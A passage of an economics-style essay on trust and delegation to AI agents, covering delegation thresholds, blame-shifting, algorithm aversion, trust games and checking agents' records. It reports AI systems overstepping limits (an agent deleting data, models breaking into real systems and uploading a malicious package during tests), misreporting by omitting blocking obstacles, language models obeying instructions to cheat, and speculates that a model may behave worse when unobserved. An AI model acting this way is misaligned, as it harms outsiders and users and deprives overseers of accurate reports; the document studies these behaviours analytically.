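The same discipline would work on an AI agent only if its behaviour depended on whether the user was likely to feel betrayed. The algorithm behind Brandon's advice did not take anyone's feelings into account. But a language model has learned from a lot of human writing about betrayal, and training that rewards satisfied users should make it less likely to upset them.

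But that training can only penalise what users notice. If a betrayal stays hidden, the user remains satisfied and the model gets the same reward. The model might therefore behave worse when nobody will find out, as Aimone and Houser found that people do, even if it cares about nothing. An experimenter could test this by making a language model the trustee and telling it in half of the trials that the user will never learn what it chose.

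The agent's developer has a more obvious reason to respond, because angry customers cost it money. Kormylo cites research showing that people who feel betrayed by a product punish the company with complaints and bad reviews. This pressure works on an AI developer only if users direct their anger at the company.

In *AI-washing* (2025), an experiment with 401 participants, people felt more betrayed by a firm that used AI while denying it than by one that truthfully said it used none (average ratings of 5.51 and 4.37). For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 people about an imagined chatbot that gives a user a good answer, then reveals that it is using their conversation to become more profitable. Banks wrote the scenario as an example of betrayal, but nobody accused the AI of disloyalty, and most had mixed feelings about it.

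More agentic AI could weaken this pressure on companies. Vanneste and Puranam expect people to think less about a system's designer as the system seems more agentic. If users blame the agent for a bad purchase, the company that earned the commission may escape blame, although only the company can change the agent or refund the money.

Anger also depends on finding out about the betrayal, which may be unpleasant. *Harnessing the Benefits of Betrayal Aversion*, a later experiment by Aimone and Houser, examines a compromise in which trustors can choose not to learn that someone betrayed them. This lets trustors avoid the pain of finding out, but trustees still cannot assume that a betrayal will go unnoticed. The logs that Cheong and colleagues propose, which would record when a provider's incentives override the user's goals, could work similarly. The suitcase buyer would not have to read her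 log after every purchase, as long as the company knew that she could.

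## Keeping control and shifting blame

After the deletion in February, Grigorev began running every destructive command himself. That choice alone does not show how much he trusted the agent. He may have doubted that it would get the next command right, or he may have wanted to make such decisions himself regardless of its record. Delegating is an equally ambiguous sign of trust, because some people do it to get the work done well and others do it so that somebody else will be responsible for the result.

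Both motives fit into the delegation threshold. Let d be the value a trustor places on deciding for herself, which she gives up by delegating even if the job goes well. Let x be the blame she escapes after a failure because an agent did the work. Keeping the task is then worth S + d and a failure costs her less, so the threshold becomes

- p* = (S + d − L − x)/(G − L − x)

The developer gains an hour from a success and loses ten from a failure. If she cares about neither control nor blame, she delegates only when the agent's chance of success is above 0.909. If deciding for herself is worth half an hour to her, this threshold rises to 0.955. If it is worth more than an hour, she turns down even an agent that never fails. Being able to shift blame lowers the threshold. If two of the ten hours lost to a failure are spent placating an angry boss, and the boss forgives failures caused by an AI,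 the threshold falls to 0.889. She then accepts an agent that succeeds nine times in ten, which she would otherwise refuse.

### Who gets to decide

*Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments with real money at stake, one on hiring and one on forecasting. Each participant could delegate decisions to an AI agent and, separately, to a human agent. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew the agents performed better, and they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human.

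If distrust of machines explained the reluctance to delegate, people should have preferred the human agent. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that a general wish to keep the decision may explain more of it. That seems right, but two other explanations are possible. Betrayal aversion could account for the difference between the agents, since people in the trading game feared betrayal by Brandon but not by the algorithm. Overconfidence could account for the underuse of both. Irlenbusch describes an experiment by Dargnies and colleagues in which managers kept hiring decisions because they overrated their own judgment, and delegated more after feedback on their errors. Such managers have overestimated S and may not care about control at all.

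Freundt, Herz and Kopp, in *Choosing (not) to choose*, measured how much people value choosing when it brings them no practical benefit. Most participants valued it, but a substantial minority were averse to it. For that minority, d is negative, and they might delegate to an agent slightly worse than themselves just to avoid deciding.

The preference for control also varies with the task. TWI Kreuzlingen's *Trust in interactions with AI systems* summarises an experiment on choices between lotteries, in which most people were happy from the start to delegate to an algorithm that maximised their average winnings. Markedly fewer delegated to an algorithm that tried to choose as they would. A simple preference for control doesn't explain this well, because the second algorithm should appeal to anyone who wants their own tastes to prevail. Perhaps people delegate a decision more readily when they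 think it has a right answer.

*Choose Your Agent* (2026) studied a negotiation among several people, who could use an AI as an adviser, as a coach or as a delegate that acted for them. It reports a "control premium", meaning that users accepted the extra mental work of having an adviser in order to stay in charge, although refusing to delegate lowered their gains. Refusing also worsened the offers available to the other players. One participant explained, "I still have full control", and another, "I don't trust AI bots". The paper treats both remarks as signs of algorithm aversion, but the first is about d in the threshold and the second is about p.

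*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 possible uses of agents. Many of their written answers expressed a wish to hand over the work but keep the final say. Respondents wanted more automation if they trusted the agent more or expected to save money, and less if they feared losing personal fulfilment. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, people want to keep formal authority, but a survey cannot show how much real authority they would exercise.

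### Algorithm aversion

Reluctance to rely on a machine is usually called algorithm aversion, a term Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced in a paper of that title. They had people choose between a human forecaster and a statistical algorithm. People who had watched the algorithm perform were especially likely to avoid it, even if they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. In the trust model, they lowered their estimate of p too far.

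Later work by the same researchers found that people use an algorithm more when they have some control over it, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'*. Other researchers found settings where people preferred a machine's judgment to a person's, a pattern called algorithm appreciation, the opposite of aversion. Irlenbusch thinks both patterns depend on context, and warns against assuming that trust is well placed just because people delegate.

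Someone may avoid an algorithm because she thinks it is worse, or because she dislikes accepting work from a machine however good it is. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates these reasons with a model adapted from research on gender discrimination. An evaluator sees a piece of work, learns whether a human or an algorithm produced it, and judges its quality. Her aversion to the algorithm is

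- [τq/(τq + τη)](μH − μA) + (cA − cH)

Here μH and μA are the abilities she expects of humans and algorithms, and cH and cA measure how much she dislikes accepting work from each. Her prior expectations about quality have precision τq, and the evidence she sees in the work has precision τη. If the two are equally precise, half of the expected difference in ability carries over into her judgment. If the evidence is nine times as precise, only a tenth does. Clear evidence of quality should therefore remove any aversion that comes from her beliefs but leave her dislike unchanged.

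Antoniou then asked 349 people in the UK to mark answers to five economics questions as correct or incorrect, paying them 50p for each one they marked accurately. Some participants had questions with a calculable answer, and others had questions that required more judgment. They read that the answers came from economists or from AI chatbots, or read nothing about the source, but the answers were identical. Attributing the answers to chatbots did not reliably lower participants' marks on either kind of question.

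The experiment could have missed a modest aversion, because fewer than 70 people saw each combination of source and question type. For the calculable questions, the test also treated any gap below 1.5 points on a scale from −5 to 5 as negligible. But the result fits a preference for control, since participants gave up no decisions; they judged finished answers and had the final say on each one.

Beliefs about the AI's ability still affect whether people delegate. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, participants who were more confident that the AI would be right were much more likely to hand it the decision. The effect was strongest in a grammar task and weakest in a visual task, where people delegated most of the time anyway.

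People also use AI without trusting it. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. One, an American medical student, received investment advice based on an invented figure but became no more cautious. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he said. His attitude makes sense for a chatbot whose answers he can ignore, because L is small. It would be riskier with an agent that had access to his brokerage account.

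### Handing over a moral choice

A preference for control should be strongest when a decision matters morally, and surveys do find that people want humans to make such decisions. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) gave 5,639 people a decision of this kind. Participants could let a $5 charity donation provide one child with a mosquito net, or switch to a $7 donation that would provide seven children with vitamin A. They could also delegate the choice to an AI or, in other groups, to another participant, in which case they would never learn the outcome. The experimenters made the donation for one in ten participants, except in a hypothetical version of the experiment.

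| Participants and stakes | Delegated to AI | Delegated to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly students, real donation | 17.0% | 6.8% |
| German and US samples, real donation | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| German and US samples, hypothetical | 25.9% | 20.7% |

In every group, most people kept the decision, as a preference for control would predict. People gave it up more often when an AI could take it, although they knew nothing about how the AI worked. Making the donation real increased delegation to the AI and reduced delegation to a person. Hüholt and Szech had predicted the first change but not the second. They suggest that an AI offers a better escape from responsibility because people can tell themselves it is the right tool for the job.

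The reasons participants gave do not obviously support this. Among students who delegated to the AI, 44 percent wrote that it would decide better and only 19 percent mentioned handing over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, 4 percent gave the first reason and 44 percent the second. Taken at face value, these answers show that the AI appealed to students because of its ability. But participants in the larger study rated AI's ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 on average when they could delegate a real donation to it, and at 2.63 when the choice was hypothetical. In the groups with a human delegate, the average was 2.47 in both cases. Some people therefore seem to have raised their opinion of the AI because they wanted to use it. The shift is small, but it means a trustor's estimate of p can depend on her wish for an excuse.

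### Whether the excuse works

Delegating may ease a person's conscience even if others still blame them. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) tested whether other people accept delegation as an excuse. At a German university, 149 people solved ten visual logic puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's bonus. The agent was either a fellow participant or an algorithm that made errors at the same rate as the people in the room. The person whose bonus was at stake could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to €4.

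| Who caused the failure | Average adjustment, human-agent group | Average adjustment, machine-agent group |
|---|---|---|
| The decision-maker | +€0.73 | +€0.85 |
| The agent | +€0.83 | +€1.30 |

People were generous even after failures, so the lighter "punishment" was a larger reward. Blaming a machine raised the reward by about 44 cents, which is probably not due to chance (p = 0.041), while blaming a person raised it by about 10 cents, which could easily be due to chance. This does not show that machines make better scapegoats than people, because the difference between the two effects could also be due to chance (p is about 0.2, by a rough calculation from the reported significance levels).

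The decision-makers did not clearly exploit the leniency either. In the machine group, 56 percent delegated, compared with 46 percent in the human group, but that difference could also be due to chance. People delegated mainly when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles, which is a sensible reason.

*Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025), a later experiment, casts more doubt on the excuse. Observers punished selfish people less if they had followed selfish advice, whether it came from an AI or a human, but considered those who followed an AI more responsible than those who followed a human. These results are compatible with the earlier ones because an adviser leaves the decision with the person. A developer who approves each command also keeps the decision, so x may be close to zero in that case.

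### Cheating through a machine

Delegation can also let people profit from dishonesty without explicitly asking for it. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) used a standard test of cheating. Participants privately saw the results of ten die rolls and reported them, earning from one cent for each reported 1 to six cents for each reported 6. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, which they instructed by writing what to report for each possible roll, choosing example reports to train it on, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

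| Method of reporting | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reporting in person | 95% |
| Writing explicit rules | About 75% |
| Choosing training examples | About 50% |
| Setting a goal | About 15% |

The percentages were almost the same in a second experiment with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate. About half delegated whichever method they had, although the method strongly affected what they asked the machine to do. If people had delegated in order to cheat, more of them should have delegated when they could set a vague goal.

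Today's agents take instructions in ordinary language, and the findings about the people who write those instructions are less alarming. When 390 people wrote instructions for the die-roll task, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked for more of it from machines than from humans. In a tax version of the task, declared earnings were subject to a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. Participants intended machines to declare 82.9 percent of the income and humans 85.0 percent, a small but statistically reliable difference.

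The agents themselves differed much more. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. Four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) carried out about 60 percent in the tax task and 95 percent in the die-roll task. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so current agents may refuse more often. An explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's instructions, reduced cheating the most. General reminders about honesty were less effective.

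This obedience makes the machine a better trustee for a dishonest trustor, who wants an agent that does what she asks. In the tax task, her p rises from at most about 0.4 with a human to about 0.6 with a machine, while the Red Cross bears the cost. A high rate of delegation to obedient agents could therefore reflect accurate trust and still harm everyone else.

Delegation can also make people less selfish, as *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports for a game about avoiding a shared loss. Köbis and colleagues had participants do the task themselves and delegate it to both kinds of agent. Afterwards, 74 percent said they would rather do it themselves in future. This preference was strongest among honest participants, but most of those who had cheated shared it.

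### Telling the motives apart

The desire to keep control and the desire to shift blame can cancel out, leaving a person's threshold unchanged. If the developer values deciding for herself at half an hour, and the excuse saves her five and a half hours' worth of blame, her threshold is still 0.909, the same as if she cared about neither. An experimenter has to change one motive at a time to separate their effects.

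Suppose participants judge which of an agent's proposed server commands are safe to run, and the result determines a stranger's bonus. Each participant then chooses whether her own judgments or an AI agent's will count. Delegating saves no effort because everyone judges the commands first, just as everyone solved the puzzles in Feier and colleagues' study. In the baseline group, participants know their own success rate and the agent's, and the stranger can see who decided and adjust the participant's pay. Three other groups each differ from the baseline in one respect.

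| Motive | Change from the baseline | Effect on delegation if the motive matters |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust | Participants do not learn the agent's success rate | Falls |
| Control preference | An equally accurate stranger's judgments replace the participant's own | Rises |
| Blame-shifting | The stranger cannot see who decided | Falls |

In the second group of the control pair, participants' own judgments don't count, so attachment to those judgments cannot reduce delegation. Telling participants their own success rate prevents overconfidence from being mistaken for a wish for control. The distrust pair needs one more question, because withholding the AI's success rate lowers delegation only if participants guess it too low or dislike unknown odds. The experimenter should ask for their guess before mentioning delegation, because the chance to delegate seemed to raise participants' opinion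 of the AI in the donation study.

Repeating the experiment in all four groups with a human agent who has the same success rate as the AI would show how much of each effect is specific to AI. Hiding who made the decision prevents blame from others but doesn't remove guilt. The experimenter could measure that guilt by comparing an agent that needs explicit instructions with one that accepts a vague goal, in a task where participants benefit from cheating.

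Blame could also discourage delegation. Irlenbusch cites research by Allen and Choudhury in which experienced workers avoided an algorithm's advice because they felt more accountable for the consequences if it was wrong. For them x is negative, and hiding who decided should increase delegation. If a company's senior engineers refuse an agent for this reason, agreeing in advance which of the agent's errors they will have to answer for might persuade them, but publishing the agent's success rate will not.

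## Reciprocity between people and AI agents

Trusting a stranger can pay because some trustees give up money to repay it. Economists call this reciprocity, which means answering kind treatment with kindness, or unkind treatment with harm, at a cost to oneself. Three separate questions arise when one of the players is an AI:

- Do people repay an AI that cooperates with them?
- Do AI models honour the trust that people place in them?
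- Does being trusted make an AI model more trustworthy, as it sometimes does with people?

The chance that delegation goes well, p, depends on how AI models treat the people who trust them. It also depends on how people treat AI models, because agents often deal with other people on their user's behalf. If a company sends an agent to negotiate with a supplier, the way the supplier's staff treat the agent affects how the delegation turns out.

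### How people treat cooperative machines

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 studies that compared people's responses to a human partner and to a machine that performed equally well. People took about the same risks with both. But they were less generous to machines, for instance when dividing money with a partner who had no say, and less likely to feel guilty about treating them badly. The gap in generosity was medium to large by the usual statistical conventions and fairly consistent across studies. Much of this evidence predates current AI, since the studies in the statistical analysis appeared between 2003 and 2024. The review's agents also included simple programs and machines that a person secretly operated.

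Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, show that people can trust a machine as much as a human and still treat it worse. In one of their experiments, 403 people in the United States played a trust game for points worth two cents each. The first mover could end the game with 30 points for each player or trust the second mover, who then chose between 70 points each and taking 100, which left the first mover with nothing. Some participants had a human partner, and others had an AI that cooperated as often as human players had. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, ran the same game with 397 people in Japan.

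| Participants | With a human partner | With an AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| US first movers who trusted | 74% | 78% |
| US second movers who repaid trust | 75% | 34% |
| Japanese first movers who trusted | 68% | 79% |
| Japanese second movers who repaid trust | 66% | 56% |

American second movers repaid an AI less than half as often as they repaid a human, although they had expected both to trust them about equally often. A first mover in this game breaks even if 3 in 7 second movers (43 percent) repay. An AI that trusted the Americans would have averaged about 24 points, less than the 30 it could have kept by not trusting them, while one that trusted the Japanese participants would have averaged about 39.

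The 10-point gap in Japan could be due to chance, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest real gap. The difference between the two countries is statistically reliable. Japanese participants who had exploited a cooperative AI also reported more guilt than Americans who had done the same, averaging 2.5 compared with 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. Both samples came from online labour markets, so they may not represent their countries well.

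The American experiments suggest that enjoyment of beating machines is not why people exploit them. In one game, participants who betrayed a cooperative partner would earn more than the partner but less than if they had cooperated. Cooperation rates were similar, at 80 percent with an AI and 86 percent with a human. In another game, the partner took a risk purely as a kindness to the participant. Of the participants who received this kindness, 43 percent repaid a human and 22 percent repaid an AI.

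A more obvious explanation for why people exploit AI agents is that an AI has no use for money. Americans still exploited the AI in the trust game when told it was earning money for an institution, but that money did not go to a particular person. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT make decisions for real participants, who kept whatever it earned. The main experiment involved 2,905 people and five games. In the trust game, the first mover could send 2 of 5 units, which the experimenters tripled, and the second mover could return any part of the 6.

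Second movers returned 2.55 units on average when a person had decided to trust them and 2.35 when ChatGPT had made that decision for the person. This is a reduction of 8 percent, whereas the repayment rate in the American experiment fell by more than half. The two games had different payoffs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people exploit a machine less when a person bears the loss. Von Schenk and colleagues also found that people care more about a machine's payoff when a human will receive it.

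First movers also trusted ChatGPT less often than they trusted people. When ChatGPT would decide how much to return, 62 percent trusted it, compared with 74 percent when a person would decide. This differs from Zhou and colleagues' overall result, perhaps because each participant made both decisions and could compare them. The caution was reasonable, because ChatGPT returned little.

Participants who could not tell whether their partner had delegated treated the partner as a human. Those who had the option to delegate did so slightly more often when they could do it secretly (41 percent against 38). A company may therefore get better terms from suppliers if it does not disclose that an AI agent is negotiating for it. Dvorak and colleagues warn that disclosure rules could worsen people's reactions to AI unless something else, such as independent testing, gives people a reason to trust it.

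### When a machine can retaliate

The players in these games met only once, so a machine that was exploited had no later round in which to respond. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had people play repeatedly against the same partner, with and without chat. Their 234 participants played seven prisoner's dilemma games, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and each game had an 80 percent chance of continuing after every round. People cooperated in 49 percent of rounds when they could not chat with the AI. One conversation before the first round raised that to 84 percent, and one before every round raised it to 85 percent.

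When people could chat with their partner before every round, those paired with the AI cooperated about 8 percentage points more often than those paired with humans. The difference was borderline significant and had faded by the last three games. Still, there was no sign that people cooperate less with an AI than with a human when they can talk to it.

Cooperation in this experiment did not have to be a kindness. In each round, two cooperating players earned 30 points each and two defecting players earned 17 each, while a lone defector earned 37 and left the partner with nothing. Suppose the partner cooperates until someone defects and never cooperates again after that. The expected totals for the whole game are

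- 30/(1 − 0.8) = 150 for a player who always cooperates,
- 37 + 0.8 × 17/(1 − 0.8) = 105 for a player who always defects.

A completely selfish player who expected this response would cooperate. GPT-5.2 was slightly more forgiving, but it still retaliated for longer than people did. It opened with cooperation in at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that one conversation was enough because the AI was so predictable.

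They also estimated which strategies people used. With a human partner, the most common was tit-for-tat (40 percent), copying the partner's last move. With the AI, nobody appeared to use tit-for-tat, and 40 percent appeared to cooperate unconditionally. The AI so rarely defected first that it is hard to tell from the data whether people are more forgiving toward machines or just had no occasion to retaliate.

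*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,152 participants. Players had a new partner in each of ten rounds, which removed the threat of retaliation, and they exchanged messages with their partner before each choice. The AI partners had instructions to be cooperative, selfish or fair, where "fair" meant balancing their own interest against the common one with a slight preference for their own.

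Only the fair agents got people to cooperate as often as human partners did. People cooperated less with the cooperative agents, even though these agents kept every promise and people rated them more trustworthy than humans. The fair agents sometimes broke their promises, and across all the agents, people cooperated most with those that broke promises occasionally. This is only a correlation, and the agents differed in other ways, including how they talked, so it does not show that an agent should break promises to earn respect.

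The main results were the same when participants did not know whether their partner was human, so the cooperative agents' behaviour, and not just the label "machine", must have encouraged people to exploit them. An agent trained to be helpful to everyone may negotiate poorly for its user. A tougher agent would bargain better, but its developer would have to make sure that it was not also tough with its own user.

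### What AI models return

In the investment game, the experimenter triples the money the trustor sends, so the trustor gains only if the trustee returns more than a third of the tripled amount. Human trustees return 37.2 percent on average, according to figures that *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* takes from Johnson and Mislin's collection of experiments. The trustor gets back about $1.12 for each dollar sent.

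The same paper tested 20 AI models between November 2025 and January 2026, but it mainly asked them to predict what another player, the trustee, would return. Each model saw five past exchanges and predicted the fraction the trustee would return next. A program used that prediction to generate five new exchanges, showed them to the model, and repeated the process 30 times. After enough rounds, the starting figures no longer affected the predictions, which reflected the model's own expectations.

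GPT-4.1's expectations were the closest to actual human behaviour. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast expected people to return less than they do. In a smaller test with GPT-4.1 as the trustee, its expectations predicted what it returned only slightly better than the human figures did (correlations of 0.823 and 0.817). The paper also found that models with more human-like expectations tended to give riskier answers on a safety test.

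There is little direct evidence on how much models give back when they are trusted, and most of it is old. The version of ChatGPT that Dvorak and colleagues used, from January 2023, often trusted other players but repaid little when they trusted it. By contrast, *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) found that ChatGPT-4 repaid trust more generously than people did unless it was instructed to be selfish. These instructions affected the results more than the choice of model or game. The models' reactions to the other player's actions also looked random, which is a serious problem for measuring reciprocity, since reciprocity consists of such reactions.

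Models are just as sensitive to wording when they move first. In *Measuring an artificial intelligence agent's trust in humans using machine incentives* (Johnson and Obradovich, 2022), a GPT-3.5 model could either accept a fixed payment or trust one of the researchers to pay more. The payments were purchases of computing from OpenAI. The model trusted him in 103 of 110 trials when the purchases were real and in 26 of 110 when they were hypothetical. After the researchers made the wording of the two versions more alike, the figures were 77 and 45, and the gap fell from 70 percentage points to 29. Xie and colleagues reported in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) that GPT-4 trusted other players in much the same way as people do.

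A good record in such games would still say little about how an agent will behave at work, for several reasons:

- **Few options:** As *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models* points out, a trust game allows only a few numerical choices with fixed payoffs. An agent with access to a server can do thousands of things that nobody listed in advance.
- **Familiarity:** Models have read about these games. Dvorak and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT justified its choices in technical language, probably because it had learned about the games from academic texts.
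- **A different temptation:** Money tempts the trustee in a game, but an agent can do damage with nothing to gain, as Grigorev's did.
- **Inconsistency between games:** GPT-5.2 expected trustees to return less than people really do, yet it almost always opened with cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### Conduct in tests

Companies' reports on their own agents are more relevant. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their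 tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

The testers were partly at fault, because they gave the models false information. But a trustor often gives wrong instructions without knowing it, as Grigorev did when he handed over the state file, and needs a trustee who stops when the facts don't fit the instructions. These failures differ from the selfish choices in the trust game because the models were doing their assigned task and the harm fell on outsiders. That harm belongs under E in the threshold formula, like the cost to the Red Cross when models obeyed instructions to cheat on taxes.

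OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra and scored about the same on most of the company's alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

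Failing to report an obstacle can do more damage than the obstacle itself. If the developer's agent cannot find a file and reports this, she can supply the file or do the job by hand with little effort. If the agent does not report it, she may find out only when the software fails. Until then, she counts the job as a success and overestimates p, which may lead her to give the agent more autonomy.

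These results don't give a failure rate for everyday work, because OpenAI tested its models on simulated tasks and Anthropic's cases came from tests in which the models were supposed to attack something. But it may matter more to a user whether the agent notices a problem, stops and reports it than how much money it would return to a stranger.

### When trust improves the trustee

So far, p has been a fixed property of the trustee. Between people, it may depend on the trustor's decision, because people sometimes behave better when someone has chosen to trust them, an effect economists call trust responsiveness. *Positive reciprocity and intentions in trust games* (McCabe, Rigdon and Smith, 2003) tested this by comparing a game in which the first mover gave up a safe payoff to trust the second mover with one in which the first mover had no alternative. The second mover faced the same payoffs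 in both games, but about two thirds of second movers repaid the first mover when trusting had been a choice, compared with about a third when it had not.

If trust can improve behaviour, visible distrust might make it worse. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Falk and Kosfeld gave 120 points to a player in the role of a worker. Each point the worker gave up produced two points for an employer. Before the worker chose how many points to give up, the employer could impose a minimum or leave the worker free to choose. A selfish worker would give up exactly the minimum, or nothing if there was none.

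| Minimum available to the employer | Average contribution if imposed | Average contribution if not imposed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 points | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| 20 points | 25.4 | 17.4 |

Imposing a minimum of 5 or 10 stopped selfish workers from contributing nothing, but it lowered the average because other workers gave less. Most of those who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. Only the minimum of 20 was high enough to make up for these reduced contributions.

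These figures may overstate the effect. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner repeated the two lower-minimum versions with 476 students in 2012 and found much weaker hidden costs. In their experiments, control was often the better choice for the employer.

Hidden costs would change the developer's decision about checking. If checking lowers the trustee's success rate from p to p − h, it costs her an additional

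- h[G − qS − (1 − q)L]

Suppose she hires a human contractor who succeeds 95 times in 100 when left alone. With the 15-minute check that catches 89 percent of failures, checking is worth 38.7 minutes per job and full autonomy is worth 27, so she should check. But if being checked lowers the contractor's success rate, the value of checking falls by 1.26 minutes for each percentage point. If he resents the checks so much that his success rate falls below about 86 percent, she would do better to leave him alone.

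### What could make an AI respond to trust

It isn't obvious why h should be nonzero for an AI agent. People respond to trust because they feel grateful, or guilty about disappointing someone. A model need not feel either, but something else could produce similar behaviour.

**Training** is one possibility. Language models learn from human writing, in which people often honor trust and resent suspicion, so the models may reproduce this pattern. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) show that training a model on documents about people can change how it treats them. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on sets of invented articles and reports about how people use AI. The sets covered the same tasks and settings but gave users different motives. In one set most users wanted to help others, and in another most wanted to exploit them.

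The copy trained on exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78 percent of harmless requests, compared with at most 2 percent for the other copies. Kumar and colleagues also placed that copy in groups with four ordinary agents in a simulation of a shared resource, and all 15 groups used up the resource too soon. When the copy trained on helpful users took its place, 14 of the 15 groups preserved the resource.

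The copies also moved first in an investment game with $10. Each saw a record of ten exchanges in which the other player had returned little. The copy trained on exploitative users then sent an average of 8 cents when the other player was a person, but $7.19 when a random device with the same record would decide how much to return. This looks like an extreme version of the betrayal aversion that Bohnet and Zeckhauser reported in people. A second model, OLMo, showed the same pattern much more weakly, sending $1.50 to a person and $3.50 to the device.

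These results suggest a slow, collective kind of trust responsiveness. Companies and journalists publish reports about how people use AI, later models learn from those reports, and the models may then treat users better or worse. A single developer would have no noticeable effect on this process, and she would not improve her agent by no longer checking it. The experiment also did not test trust responsiveness directly, because the documents described how users treat other people, not whether they trust AI, and the model was the trustor in the game.

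**Instructions** work faster. A developer could write in her agent's instructions that she trusts it and relies on it to tell her about problems. Instructions clearly affect models. Selfish and unselfish roles changed how they played trust games, and added instructions in Codex affected whether they reported obstacles. But any benefit may come from the request to report problems rather than from the statement of trust. The developer also gives up nothing by saying she trusts the agent, whereas trustees in the game with the safe alternative knew that the first mover had given something up to trust them. She can say it while checking every command, and the agent may have no way of finding out.

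**The developer's reputation** is the most familiar mechanism. As more people trust its agents, a company has more customers to lose and may work harder to make the agents reliable, but it would be responding to the risk of losing business rather than to the trust itself. Similarly, an agent that behaves well now to get wider permissions later is responding to the prospect of those permissions.

None of the experiments described here gave an agent more autonomy and measured whether its conduct changed, though such a test would be fairly easy to run. The experimenter could give an agent the same office tasks several hundred times, with some necessary files missing and some tempting but forbidden shortcuts available. In half the trials, the agent would read that its user had turned off permission prompts because she trusted it. In the other half, it would read that they were off by default.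 If the agent responds to trust, it should report more missing files and take fewer shortcuts when the user has chosen to trust it.

In both halves, the agent should also read that someone will review a full log afterwards. Otherwise it might infer from the user's trust that nobody is watching and behave worse, which could hide any improvement caused by the trust. Another group, with permission prompts switched on, would show whether checking lowers an agent's success rate, as control lowered the performance of Falk and Kosfeld's workers, or raises it by deterring bad behaviour.

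Without such results, a developer has little reason to think that checks will make her agent less reliable. She can choose checks based on their cost and how many failures they catch, without worrying that the agent will take offence, as a contractor might.

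## Repeated delegation: learning, checking and wider permissions

The right check depends on p, the chance that the agent does a job well, which a developer does not know when the agent is new. If she delegates often, she can estimate p from the agent's record. She can start with small jobs, see how they turn out, and widen the agent's permissions as the record grows. How far she can safely widen them depends on the length of the record and on whether the agent would behave the same way with more at stake.

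### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate f, and each job is independent of the others. The chance that it completes n jobs in a row without a failure is

- (1 − f)ⁿ

The developer who gains one hour from a success and loses ten from a failure can tolerate a failure rate of up to 1/11, or 9.1 percent. An agent with exactly that rate has a 4.7 percent chance of completing 32 jobs in a row. After 32 successes in a row, she can therefore rule out a higher failure rate with 95 percent confidence. If a failure loses her a hundred hours instead of ten, the tolerable rate falls to about 1 percent and she needs 302 successes in a row.

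A Bayesian would start with a guess about p and revise it after every job. In the version that *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* describes, the starting guess works like a number of imagined past successes and failures. With one of each, the estimate of p after n clean runs is

- (n + 1)/(n + 2)

This estimate rises above 10/11 after ten clean runs. Delegating the next job then has a positive expected payoff, but there is still a 35 percent chance that the agent's true success rate is below the threshold.

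| Loss from failure, relative to gain | Highest tolerable failure rate | Clean runs until the next job is a good bet | Clean runs for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 10 | 32 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 100 | 302 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 | 2,998 |

The stricter test also rejects many acceptable agents. An agent that succeeds 92 times in 100 is good enough for this developer, but it has only a 7 percent chance of completing 32 jobs without a failure. If the agent fails once, she can extend the test instead of starting again. With one failure in 51 jobs, she can still rule out a failure rate above 9.1 percent with the same confidence.

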